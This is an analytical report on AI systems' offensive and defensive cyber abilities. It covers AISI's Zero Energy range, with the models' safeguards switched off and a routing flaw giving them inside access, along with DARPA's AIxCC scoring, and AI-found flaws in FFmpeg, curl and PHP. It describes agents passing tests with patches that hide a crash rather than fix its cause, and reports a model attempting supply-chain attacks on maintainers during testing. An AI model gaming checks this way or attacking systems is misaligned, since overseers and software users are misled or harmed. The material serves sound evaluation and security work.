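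AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI had already raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, but progress still outpaced them.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, failed every run of Zero Energy, which makes the jump to GPT-6 Astra look abrupt. The two models had scored similarly on Irregular's self-contained network challenges, where Sol averaged 94% and Astra 100%. Scoring Zero Energy only as solved or not solved may exaggerate the difference between them, since Sol could have failed every run because of one difficult step.

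### What AISI's setup left out

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with attacks, so the models may have done far more in these tests than a member of the public could get them to do.

The models also started from a better position than AISI had intended. A mistake in a router's settings let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network and reach protected internal systems without first breaking into a machine on the outside. They still had no login details. AISI calls this "assumed compromise", as quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The range therefore tested what the models could do once inside and provides little evidence about how well they could get in. AISI plans to strengthen the barriers in the next version and to test models from both outside and inside the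 network.

AISI had turned off a group of Windows security features because they worked poorly on its simulated machines. One of them, Credential Guard, protects login secrets held in a computer's memory. Its absence may have helped the models, since attackers often use stolen login secrets to move from one Windows machine to the next. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

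The network was smaller than many companies' networks and ran entirely on its own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage accounts. It had no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that companies accumulate. Not all of these differences make an attack easier, because careless users and forgotten systems often provide an easy way in. AISI also did not test whether the models could go on to steal data or cause damage.

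The most important omission was a human defence team. Software on each machine could block an attack automatically, but nobody was watching for intruders or could remove them. A model could fail repeatedly in Zero Energy and carry on, so the test was closer to developing an exploit in private than to attacking the live networks that Heelan had doubts about. The results fit this, as GPT-6.2 Astra eventually succeeded in every run, but its slowest run took eleven times as long as its fastest.

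The time taken would matter much more against active defenders. Suppose a security team had a 5% chance of catching the intruder in each hour. The chance of remaining undetected for t hours would be

0.95ᵗ.

That is about 45% over GPT-6.2 Astra's median time and 11% over GPT-6 Astra's. The 5% is invented, but it shows how two models with equally perfect records on the range could perform very differently against a defended company. An intruder could also improve its chances by avoiding detection better, but GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than Sol at this in Irregular's tests.

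AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post. That is a fair description of the models' ability on this network, since better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could all have improved the results. The results are not a minimum for attacks on real companies, which have defenders and protections that this network lacked and that could lower the success rate.

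### Known techniques and original research

In April 2026, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that models like Mythos Preview were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities" (Clarke, *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers*). Much of the evidence from networks at the time supported him. *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) cites an Anthropic test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 stole all the personal data in a simulation of the Equifax breach, one of the costliest cyberattacks in history. The model immediately recognised a published flaw and wrote an exploit for it without looking anything up.

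The models could not have solved Zero Energy just by recalling a published attack, because the network was private and nobody had written down a route through it. AISI reports that they designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the defended systems and combined what they learned from different machines. When a tool didn't work, they repaired it or built their own. They used their knowledge of cryptography and the internals of operating systems and network protocols. AISI called this original and experimental security research, and had not seen it in its earlier ranges.

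This is hard to reconcile with the view that models can only replay attacks from their training data. It is still consistent with a more modest view, that models combine familiar methods in new ways but do not invent new kinds of attack. For example, the models made a real discovery when they found the router mistake, which AISI's review had missed, but they exploited it by faking the origin of a connection, which is an old trick.

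AISI's earlier ranges are weak evidence about whether the behaviour is new, because they contained a planted path and so gave models less need to do research. Sol's failure is better evidence, because Sol faced the same network and goal. The judgement that the research was original is also less certain than the count of solved runs, because a person has to decide whether an idea is new, whereas a program can check a solved run by comparing two password hashes.

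Horne held to his view in November, saying that AI had not invented new ways of attacking, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*. The NCSC had studied a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It found that the attackers exploited old weaknesses but worked faster, more persistently and at lower cost, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. This doesn't contradict AISI's findings. Criminals may not need original research while old weaknesses remain open, and they may not have access to versions of the strongest models without safeguards.

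The experiments also bear on how much models depend on checks that people build. When a network has no planned route, nobody can specify the steps to success in advance, but a model can create its own check by designing an experiment whose result shows whether an idea is worth pursuing. This fits Karpathy's emphasis on feedback. It also fits the view that progress in hacking comes from better reasoning, because designing a good experiment is a general skill that is hard to score automatically.

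### OpenAI's Critical rating and the NCSC's response

OpenAI's scale for dangerous abilities is called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI explained in August 2026 that a model reaches the highest cyber level, Critical, if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

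OpenAI had rated Sol High, the level below Critical. In August it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and the model became its first with that rating when it was released in September. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also reports that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench and found zero-days in browsers and operating systems by itself. That evidence concerns the first condition.

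Constantin reports that AISI considers Zero Energy to support the Critical rating for both Astra models. The range is relevant mainly to the second condition, and it covers only part of an attack, since the models started partway in and stopped before any theft. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible, because AISI's network followed good practice but lacked some important protections.

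The rating is also for the model without its safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published its results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He advised organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date, fix flaws in exposed systems within hours instead of days, and disconnect old systems they cannot update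 or monitor.

Haigh wrote that the test did not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He expected such attacks to be detectable, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, but detection only helps defenders who react in time. His estimate for real companies is based on the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees, since nobody had run the models against a sample of real networks.

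He also expected open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they lag the leading models by four to six months. That forecast is uncertain because AISI's comparison of open and closed models used mostly easier, self-contained tasks. If the lag is longer on difficult attacks, as Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench suggest, defenders may have more time than Haigh forecast.

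## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: how success was checked and what the results show

From 2023 to August 2025, DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), in which automatic systems had to find and repair flaws in real open-source software. Repairs are harder to check than discoveries, because a crash proves that a flaw exists but no test can fully prove that a repair is right. The same teams did both jobs with largely the same models, so the contest comes close to isolating the effect of a weaker check, although repairing flaws also takes a different skill from finding them.

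Unlike DARPA's 2016 contest, AIxCC did not ask for exploits. Forty-two teams entered, and after a semifinal in August 2024, DARPA gave seven finalists $2 million each (DARPA, 2024). For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in 24 projects, including the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. They based most of the flaws on old published ones but wrote them from scratch, so that a model could not recall the answer from its training data. About half could be anywhere in a project. The rest were introduced by recent changes to the code, and the system had to find what those changes had broken.

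Each system ran for about 143 hours in the summer of 2025, with up to $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. It had almost no internet access, and the rules forbade human help.

### How the scoring worked

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) counted a flaw only if an input could reach it through a harness and crash the program. This left out every flaw that lacked an automatic check. It did not limit the contest to memory errors, because sanitizers for Java can also report such things as a file path that leads outside its permitted folder. A system could earn points in four ways:

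1. A proof of concept, which the rules call a proof of vulnerability, earned up to 2 points if it crashed the program reliably. Where the task concerned a recent change, the input had to cause the crash only once the change was in place. Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC’s competition format* (2024) describes a stricter draft rule for the semifinal, under which the input had to set off a particular sanitizer. The final accepted any reproducible crash.
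2. A patch earned up to 6 points. The patched program had to build, pass its functional tests, and survive every input that any team or the organisers had found for that flaw.
3. Assessing a report earned up to 1 point. The organisers sent out warnings in the style of static-analysis tools, which look for flaws by reading code without running it, and the system had to judge whether each warning was true.
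4. A bundle linked findings about the same flaw. It earned half the combined value of the proof of concept and the patch, plus up to 3 points for including the matching report. A wrong link cost as much as a right one would have earned.

The first three awards shrank with time. For a proof of concept or a patch, the multiplier was

0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time).

The total for each challenge was then multiplied by

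1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of submissions that were accurate.

Suppose a challenge lasts 24 hours. A system submits a proof of concept after 6 hours, which earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points, and a patch after 12 hours, which earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. Linking the two correctly adds half of their combined 6.25 points, or about 3.1. All three submissions are accurate, so the system keeps the full 9.4 points.

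If the system had also submitted nine useless patches, r would be 3 ÷ 12 and the multiplier 0.68, leaving 6.4 points. The score falls much further, to 0.7 points, if a rival's input still crashes the patched program. The patch then earns nothing, the bundle subtracts about 0.9 points, and two of the three submissions count as inaccurate. DARPA's scoring therefore gave teams a strong reason to test their patches more thoroughly than the obvious checks required.

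### Results, and which totals to trust

Together, the finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal, teams found 37% and patched 25%.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, from the award ceremony, gave a total of 70 planted flaws, which led to lower rates of 77% found and 61% patched. CyberScoop reported those rates, and a DARPA podcast repeated the total of 70. DARPA later corrected the total to 63. That is the better figure, because *SoK*, the systematic study of the contest, also uses it and is based on the official competition database. The 68% is the share of all planted flaws that teams patched, although DARPA's corrected page in one place still describes it as a share of the flaws teams had identified. The teams patched 80% of the flaws they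 found.

The rise since the semifinal is a poor measure of how fast AI improved. The semifinal's challenges were different and came from only five projects, and a system could score for a patch only if it had first produced its own proof of concept. In the final, teams had much more freedom in how they ran their systems, and the organisers deliberately made some flaws easy to find.

The table combines the final scores with the patch and spending figures from *SoK*. Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million.

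| Team | Score | Accurate patches | Total spending | Of which language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 | $29,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 | $21,100 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 | $11,500 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 | $2,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 | $1,100 |
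| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 | $600 |

The ranking mostly reflects which systems kept running, so a low score is weak evidence of poor hacking ability. Wireshark's compiled files took up about a terabyte, which probably crashed the systems of Trail of Bits and Theori, since both largely stopped scoring around then. Lacrosse's central machine ran out of memory. Theori also lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Team Atlanta itself attributes its result to "extreme engineering reliability" as well as new methods.

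DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task, meaning a proof of concept, patch, report assessment or bundle. This figure looks too low. At that price, DARPA's total of $359,000 would pay for roughly 2,360 successes, but the counts in *SoK* add up to only about 430 correct submissions excluding duplicates, or more than $800 each. DARPA probably counted the many duplicates. Lacrosse alone submitted over 1,200 inputs for a single flaw. Team Atlanta's total spending comes to about $3,300 per accurate patch and Theori's to about $1,600, excluding the cost of building the systems. Those amounts are still well below many of the rewards companies pay for a reported flaw, which DARPA says can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

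The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. In August 2025 DARPA counted 18, six in C code and 12 in Java, and 11 patches, all for Java. *SoK* later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. The later count is probably more complete, because the organisers were still reporting flaws to the projects when DARPA published its count. Neither count gives a success rate, because nobody knows how many real flaws the code contained. According to OpenSSF, Team Atlanta used its follow-up software after the contest to find another 25 flaws in 16 projects, and the projects have fixed nine of them.

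### What fuzzing alone could have found

DARPA's totals don't show how many of the 54 finds needed a language model. *SoK* estimates this from runs of ordinary fuzzers, which use no language model, on the harnesses that led to planted flaws. Each harness had three runs of up to six hours on 16 processor cores. The test was not independent, since many of the researchers came from Team Atlanta and others worked for the organisers or two other finalists, but anyone with the contest's software can repeat it.

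| | Planted flaws | Found by fuzzing alone | Found only by the teams | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

So this amount of fuzzing could not find 22 of the 54 flaws the teams found (41%). It could find the other 32, though teams may have used a model to find some of those. It could also find two flaws that every team missed.

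The researchers credit most of the 22 flaws to language models, and that seems right. Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain added little to basic fuzzing except language models, yet each found several flaws that fuzzing missed. Two other teams used conventional methods to steer their fuzzers towards the changed code, but this did not lead them to any recently introduced flaw that the other teams had missed. But nobody has run the same system with and without its models, and a longer fuzzing run might have found some of the 22.

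The models made the biggest difference in Java. Fuzzing alone found 75% of the flaws in C but only 17% of those in Java, while DARPA says the teams did about equally well in both. Java programs often require input in a strict format, such as a spreadsheet or a PDF containing a form, or they decode or decompress the input before it reaches the faulty code. Fuzzing's random changes almost always break the format. A language model can read the code, work out what input it needs, and write a short script that builds a valid file with the dangerous value in the right place.

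The same check applied to the fuzzer and the model, so the extra finds came from better guesses, as with Google's model-written harnesses. The model also had a hint for 15 of the 22 flaws, because those tasks pointed to a recent change. But everyone missed two flaws in curl because the input had to pass through several steps of scrambling or encryption, and the models made mistakes along the way.

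Even with this strong check, some systems discarded correct answers. One flaw in systemd, a core component of many Linux systems, crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each input up to 100 times, but competing systems that ran it only once discarded inputs that would have scored. Five flaws in another program were in the same function and differed only by line number, so several systems treated them as one flaw and discarded the rest. Both problems make the systems look slightly worse at finding flaws than they were.

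### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

A patch that stops a program from crashing may have repaired the flaw or only hidden it. To see how often tests miss the difference, *SoK* asked two AI agents to patch the 63 flaws, giving them a crashing input for each. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code and a simple agent from Team Atlanta's system. A program checked whether the patched software built, no longer crashed on that input, and passed its functional tests. Two experts then read the patches that had passed.

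Claude Code produced passing patches for 53 flaws, and the experts judged 20 of them wrong, or 38%. They judged 26 of the simpler agent's 57 passing patches wrong, or 46%. Some patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without correcting the error that caused it. One stopped an image library from crashing but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Another prevented a crash by no longer releasing a piece of memory, so the program's memory use slowly grew.

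The contest's own check was stricter because, as *AIxCC curl details* (2025) explains, rivals could attack each other's patches. These attacks expose patches that block one route to a flaw but leave another open. But if only one team found a flaw, there might be just one or two inputs to test the patch with, and no crashing input can reveal that the colours are wrong. DARPA also had to write rules against some tricks, such as fixing a fault in how a program releases memory by deleting every instruction that releases it, and it kept the right to have people review the patches.

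By the contest's count, 84% of Team Atlanta's patches and 79% of Trail of Bits' were accurate. *PatchIsland*, which describes Team Atlanta's patching software, reports repairs for 31 of 43 flaws. Theori and Fuzzing Brain had much lower accuracy, largely because they submitted many invalid patches for one or two challenges, so their figures don't mean that most of their repair ideas were bad. Shellphish got all 11 of its patches right. Its system fuzzed the repaired program for five minutes before submitting a patch, which may have helped, but 11 patches is a small sample and the system filtered its patches heavily.

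*PatchBench* (Vaughan, 2026), a newer benchmark, supports the same conclusion. It reports that checking only whether the crash stops inflates the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average, which means about 45% of the patches that pass this check are wrong. The agents also often reproduced the developers' published patch from memory, a problem AIxCC largely avoided by planting new flaws.

If a developer trained a model as good as Claude Code was here by rewarding every patch that passed such tests, more than a third of the rewards would at first go to wrong repairs. These errors are systematic, because hiding the symptom is often easier than finding the cause, and systematic errors mislead training most. Wei's argument therefore implies that AI should improve more slowly at repairing flaws than at finding them.

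The contest results neither confirm nor refute the claim that AI masters checkable tasks first. Between the semifinal and the final, the share of planted flaws that teams found rose 2.3-fold and the share they patched rose 2.7-fold, so patching did not lag behind finding. However, a team can hardly patch a flaw it hasn't found, so much of the rise in patching follows from better finding. Among the flaws that teams found, the share they patched rose from about two-thirds to 80%. DARPA also awarded three times as many points for a patch as for a proof of concept, which presumably led teams to put more effort into patching.

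A later test fits the forecast less well. In Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, the best agents of early 2026 correctly patched about 45 of the same 63 flaws, up from 33 for Claude Code in the original study. Among patches that passed the automatic tests, the share that was wrong fell from 38% to about 20%. This is a large gain in about a year on the part of the task that those tests don't measure. The skill may have carried over from other training, which Karpathy allows for. DARPA had also promised to publish the challenges soon after the final, so the newer models may have been trained on some of them. Team Atlanta ran each agent only once and singled out the best, so luck plays some part in the result, although the original figure benefited from combining three runs. Without a matching retest of how well new models find these 63 flaws, it is unclear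 whether finding or patching improved faster.

### Judging a report without a crash

The static-analysis reports had the most one-sided check, because a crash can show that a report is true but failing to produce one doesn't show that it is false. The organisers sent out 13 reports, eight true and five false. Trail of Bits answered only when it had a matching crash, so it answered just one, correctly. Team Atlanta followed nearly the same rule and answered eight, but it wrongly matched crashes to two of the false reports.

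Two teams, 42-b3yond-6ug and Shellphish, relied mainly on a language model's judgment and answered all 13 reports. 42-b3yond-6ug got 10 right and Shellphish got 9. Calling every report true would have got 8 right. Thirteen reports are too few to prove much, but the results give no sign that models could judge reports well without a check.

### Rented models and a search loop

DARPA changed its rules to allow custom models in the final, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025), but Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) reports that Team Atlanta was the only team known to have used models it had trained further itself. These were small versions of Meta's Llama specialised in C code. About 94% of the teams' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI for models that any customer could pay to use.

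AIxCC therefore provides evidence about using automatic checks during search, but little about using them in training. The companies that rented out the models may well have trained them against automatic checks on code, but the contest results can't show how much that training contributed.

Theori relied on the models most. Its lead, Tyler Nighswander, told Infosecurity Magazine that the system would still work without its non-AI parts. The system first had models list suspicious places in the code and filter out the unlikely ones. One agent then looked for an input that reached a suspicious place, and another changed that input so that it triggered the flaw. The agents could run the program, read its output and use a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing at each step. If an attempt failed, they used the results to try again.

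Team Atlanta combined this kind of loop with heavy fuzzing and used near misses, which earn nothing under the contest's rules, to help the search. When a model's input nearly caused a crash, the system passed it to the fuzzers as a starting point. When a fuzzer's input reached suspicious code without triggering the flaw, the system passed it to the models.

Trail of Bits avoided the most expensive reasoning models. Its engineers believed that a mid-range model would be enough if they divided the work into small, well-defined steps and used conventional tools wherever those sufficed. The team came second even though its system stopped scoring less than halfway through the contest. In 2025, good engineering combined with a reliable check could make up for much of what a cheaper model lacked.

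## Flaws that AI systems found in real software

AIxCC's organisers knew where most of the flaws were because they had planted them. Nobody has a list of the flaws in ordinary software, so someone has to confirm that a reported flaw exists, that it is new and that an attacker could use it. A crash shows only that the flaw exists. The number of flaws an AI system reports therefore means little unless we know who confirmed them and how.

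### Discoveries from SQLite to FFmpeg

In 2024, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for flaws in source code, found a memory error in SQLite, a small database built into most phones and browsers. Sanitizers, which detect memory errors as a program runs, can confirm such a flaw. Big Sleep later found 13 flaws in FFmpeg, which processes video for browsers and streaming services, according to depthfirst's *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg*.

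The security company XBOW used AI to search websites for flaws. These flaws rarely cause a crash that would confirm them, so XBOW built validators, which automatically test whether a reported flaw is real. For example, if the AI claims that an attacker could run a script in another visitor's browser, a validator can load the page and check whether the script runs. This works well, but each kind of flaw needs its own validator.

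Anthropic claimed far more discoveries in February 2026. Its researchers had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find about 500 "validated high-severity vulnerabilities", according to a blog post quoted in *Vulnerability Research Isn't Cooked; It's Burned Beyond Recognition* (Jericho, 2026). The CGIF flaw came from this search, which targeted memory corruption. Anthropic validated the vulnerabilities and rated their severity itself.

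*LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the model needed no special tools or prompts, and that some of the flaws had gone undetected for decades in heavily fuzzed projects. Jericho, a sceptic, thinks such results take much more preparation. When he tried a simple version of the method with ChatGPT a couple of years earlier, it made up every flaw it reported, and even some of the files. But he offers no evidence about Anthropic's set-up, and his test used a much older model. One of Schneier's readers made the better objection that Anthropic had described only three of the hundreds of flaws, so outsiders could not check the total.

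In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, only through a restricted programme called Project Glasswing. Outside firms reviewed some of the model's findings, which makes its results more credible than the February total. But by late May they had checked fewer than a tenth of the candidate flaws. They found that 91% of those they checked were real. If they started with the most promising candidates, the share is lower among the rest.

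The company depthfirst searched FFmpeg after Big Sleep and Mythos Preview had done so. It had no access to Mythos Preview and used other models. It says its agent found 21 more flaws for about $1,000 and produced an input to reproduce each one. The company says eight of the flaws have numbers in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but it lists nine, and those nine plus 12 others make up the 21. It reports that those 12 have been fixed, which suggests that FFmpeg's developers accepted them as real faults.

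Twelve of the 21 flaws date from 2012 or earlier, so they had survived many years of fuzzing and human review. The reproducing inputs prove that all 21 flaws exist, but some are more useful to an attacker than others. For one flaw, depthfirst showed that a malicious video stream could control what the program does next. Another lets an attacker read a single byte outside the permitted memory, and a third makes the program allocate about two gigabytes of memory.

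According to depthfirst, its search of FFmpeg cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's. The difference in cost is a poor measure of which system is better, because the searches found different flaws and neither company has reported how many it missed.

### How curl's maintainers changed their minds

Daniel Stenberg, who created the file-transfer tool curl and leads its development, said in May 2025 that the project had not seen "a single valid security report done with AI help" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A summary of his talk, *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, describes reports from chatbots that named functions curl does not have, or treated any use of certain common functions as a flaw. The reports were long and elaborate, and maintainers had to check every claim by hand. Many of the senders could have found the mistake by trying to reproduce the flaw.

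The project stopped paying for valid reports on 1 February 2026 because it was receiving so much junk. But Stenberg told the FOSDEM conference that AI tools could sometimes find flaws other tools had missed (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

By April, Stenberg no longer considered junk reports a problem. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that almost all showed signs of AI use. Some 15–16% described a confirmed vulnerability, about the same share as in 2024, before the surge in AI reports. Maintainers now had too many good reports, which he called a "plain security report tsunami" (quoted in Willison, 2026). By late May, the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Willison (2026) in *The pressure*.

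The improvement probably has two causes. Early users often asked a chatbot to read some code and describe a flaw, then sent in whatever it wrote. By 2026 an agent could first try to reach the suspicious code and trigger the flaw, which weeds out most of the invented ones. Curl had also just stopped paying for reports, so people had less reason to send junk. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Those projects are unlikely to have all stopped paying at the same time, so better tools probably explain much of the change. But his poll was informal, and maintainers who were getting a lot of reports had more reason to answer it.

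Mythos, the most publicised model, found only one vulnerability in curl (Stenberg 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). The low count may reflect the state of curl's code more than the model's ability, because many other people were already searching the same code with AI and serious flaws in curl are rare. In May, Stenberg said that every vulnerability found in the last few years had been of low or medium severity, and that the last high-severity one dated from October 2023.

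In November 2026 curl received a large set of AI reports that all came with a demonstration. The project had joined OSS-Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic searches important open-source projects for flaws. The first email listed 45 supposed vulnerabilities, each with a reproducer, meaning an input or short program that shows the problem. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

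- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs with no security importance.
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real fault, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. About 43% of other reports to curl in 2026 described ordinary bugs, and if the April figure of 15–16% for vulnerabilities held all year, nearly 60% described a real fault. The reports with reproducers were therefore much more likely than the others to identify a real fault, but no more likely to identify a vulnerability.

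The comparison is rough because five vulnerabilities are a small sample, some of the other reports probably had reproducers too, and curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Even so, the result is what one would expect, because a reproducer shows that curl does something wrong but not whether an attacker could benefit. That depends on how people use curl, and no program can determine it. Stenberg writes that the AI tends to find problems that no user has ever run into.

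The maintainers' workload also depends on the share of reports that are vulnerabilities. At 11%, they have to assess about nine reports to find one. Some of the fixes Anthropic suggested were almost exactly right, but most of the faults still needed human work, and 11 remained unfixed when Stenberg wrote. He was wondering whether curl should stay in the programme if the findings continued to be trivial. Stenberg (2026) says the project also stopped keeping most reports secret from 26 October, asking people to file low- and medium-severity flaws publicly so that anyone could help to assess and fix them.

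### The PHP flaws and the exploits that did not work

In October 2026 the makers of PHP, the programming language behind around 70% of websites, fixed two flaws that could let an attacker take over a site without a password. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, each scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. The security company Calif found them first and built working exploits in early August, using both AI and human expertise, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which relays a report in WIRED. OpenAI and the Google-owned security company Wiz later found them independently with AI tools. Wiz's researchers also demonstrated attacks on WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three popular systems for managing websites, as Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports.

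More than one team produced a working attack on this bug, which is stronger confirmation than a crash. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that a PHP process that runs out of memory can abandon half-built data, which PHP's clean-up code then treats as complete. The PHP Foundation's review found that the maintainers had known about the issue for two years but had not considered it urgent. Some people had judged the weaknesses too complex to exploit. Wiz's Sagi Tzadik told WIRED that no attacker, "at least, not a human one", could have used the bug.

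AI may therefore have contributed more to building exploits for the flaws than to finding them. That would fit the claim that AI masters checkable tasks first, because building an exploit is the stage that can best be checked automatically. The support is weak, though, because the published accounts do not separate the models' work from the experts'. Calif's Ryan Austin warned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts".

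Many people then published their own exploits, but most didn't work reliably on real systems, according to a security researcher quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026). He said many were "vibe coded", meaning someone had an AI write them without examining the code closely. TecnoAndroid's *PHP2Shell* (2026) says some exploits failed because they assumed plainly insecure settings or needed a second flaw in the website, while others only crashed PHP.

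Unlike the false reports to curl, these exploits targeted real flaws, and the people who wrote them could have tested them. But a test on a machine with unusually weak settings shows only that the exploit works there. The same limit applies to some of the genuine successes. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers he had deliberately made easy to attack, according to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The head of Trail of Bits said his company had an exploit that worked against normal, well-protected configurations, but it did not release the exploit, so outsiders could not check the claim.

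The broken exploits also led some people to doubt the danger. On the day of the release, the developer Elias Taylor argued that others had badly underestimated how hard the flaws were to turn into a reliable attack. He was right about most of the public exploits, but Wiz and the software company Datadog had documented attacks that ran the attackers' code.

Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* describes a better-controlled test. The security company gave five models the same working exploit and asked each to adapt it to recover a flag from a private copy of a realistic website. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 ran code on a local copy but failed against the remote site after more than 20 hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never completed the first step.

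All five models had the same goal and the same starting exploit, so the difference must come mainly from the models. Hacktron concludes that the flaws are reliably exploitable but that an exploit must be adapted to each target, which takes skill. However, the company reports only one outcome per model and sells AI security services.

### Severity, duplicates and failed searches

Published totals combine flaws of very different importance, and people often disagree about how important a flaw is, so a count of "high-severity" flaws depends on who rates them. *Curl Haxx Curl* (2026), from the tracking site stack.watch, counts 69 published curl vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with nine in each of the two previous years. It gives the 2026 flaws an average severity of 7.6 out of 10, up from 5.8. Yet in May, curl's maintainers had rated every recent flaw low or medium. Some serious flaws may have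 turned up later in the year, but the two sources are probably also using different standards.

Google's threat researchers found that half of the vulnerabilities discovered by AI could let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of vulnerabilities in general, according to the newsletter AI Central (2026). AI may be good at finding dangerous flaws, but researchers may also direct it at software where such flaws are likely, or be more inclined to mention AI when the discovery is impressive than when it is an ordinary bug, like the 36 in curl.

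Adding up different companies' totals would also count some flaws more than once. Three groups found the PHP flaws, and Stenberg reports that curl now receives detailed duplicate reports that people could not have written by themselves. People who run similar models on the same code are likely to find many of the same flaws.

Most failed searches are unpublished. Calif says its series *MAD Bugs* pairs AI models with human experts and publishes "whatever falls out", so readers do not learn how often the searches found nothing. Heelan's experiment on the Linux kernel is an exception, because he also counted failed runs. Mythos Preview found a single flaw in curl, and that result is public largely because a maintainer chose to write about it.

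Without the failures, nobody can say what share of the flaws in a program an AI system finds. One way to estimate it is to run the system on an old version whose flaws are already known. The team at depthfirst asked whether its agent could rediscover what Big Sleep and Mythos Preview had found in FFmpeg, but published only the new flaws. Had the agent found four of Big Sleep's 13, for example, its detection rate for those flaws would have been

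4 ÷ 13 = 31%.

Its rate for all flaws would probably be lower, since a flaw that one AI system has found is likely to be among the easier ones for another.

### Flaws without a crash

If verifiability decides what AI finds first, AI should have found mostly memory errors and far fewer logic errors. The FFmpeg results fit this prediction, as all 21 flaws involve mishandling memory or the numbers that control it. But the results would look much the same whether or not AI was good at finding logic errors, because depthfirst's agent was designed to report only flaws that it could confirm by running the program, and FFmpeg is written mainly in C, where memory errors are common.

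In curl, by contrast, AI seems to have helped people find dozens of flaws that a sanitizer would not normally catch. Stenberg counts 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026 up to November, and says a language that prevents memory errors would probably have avoided only 14 (17%). He does not say how many of the 81 came from AI-assisted reports, but most of them probably did, since almost every report now involves AI.

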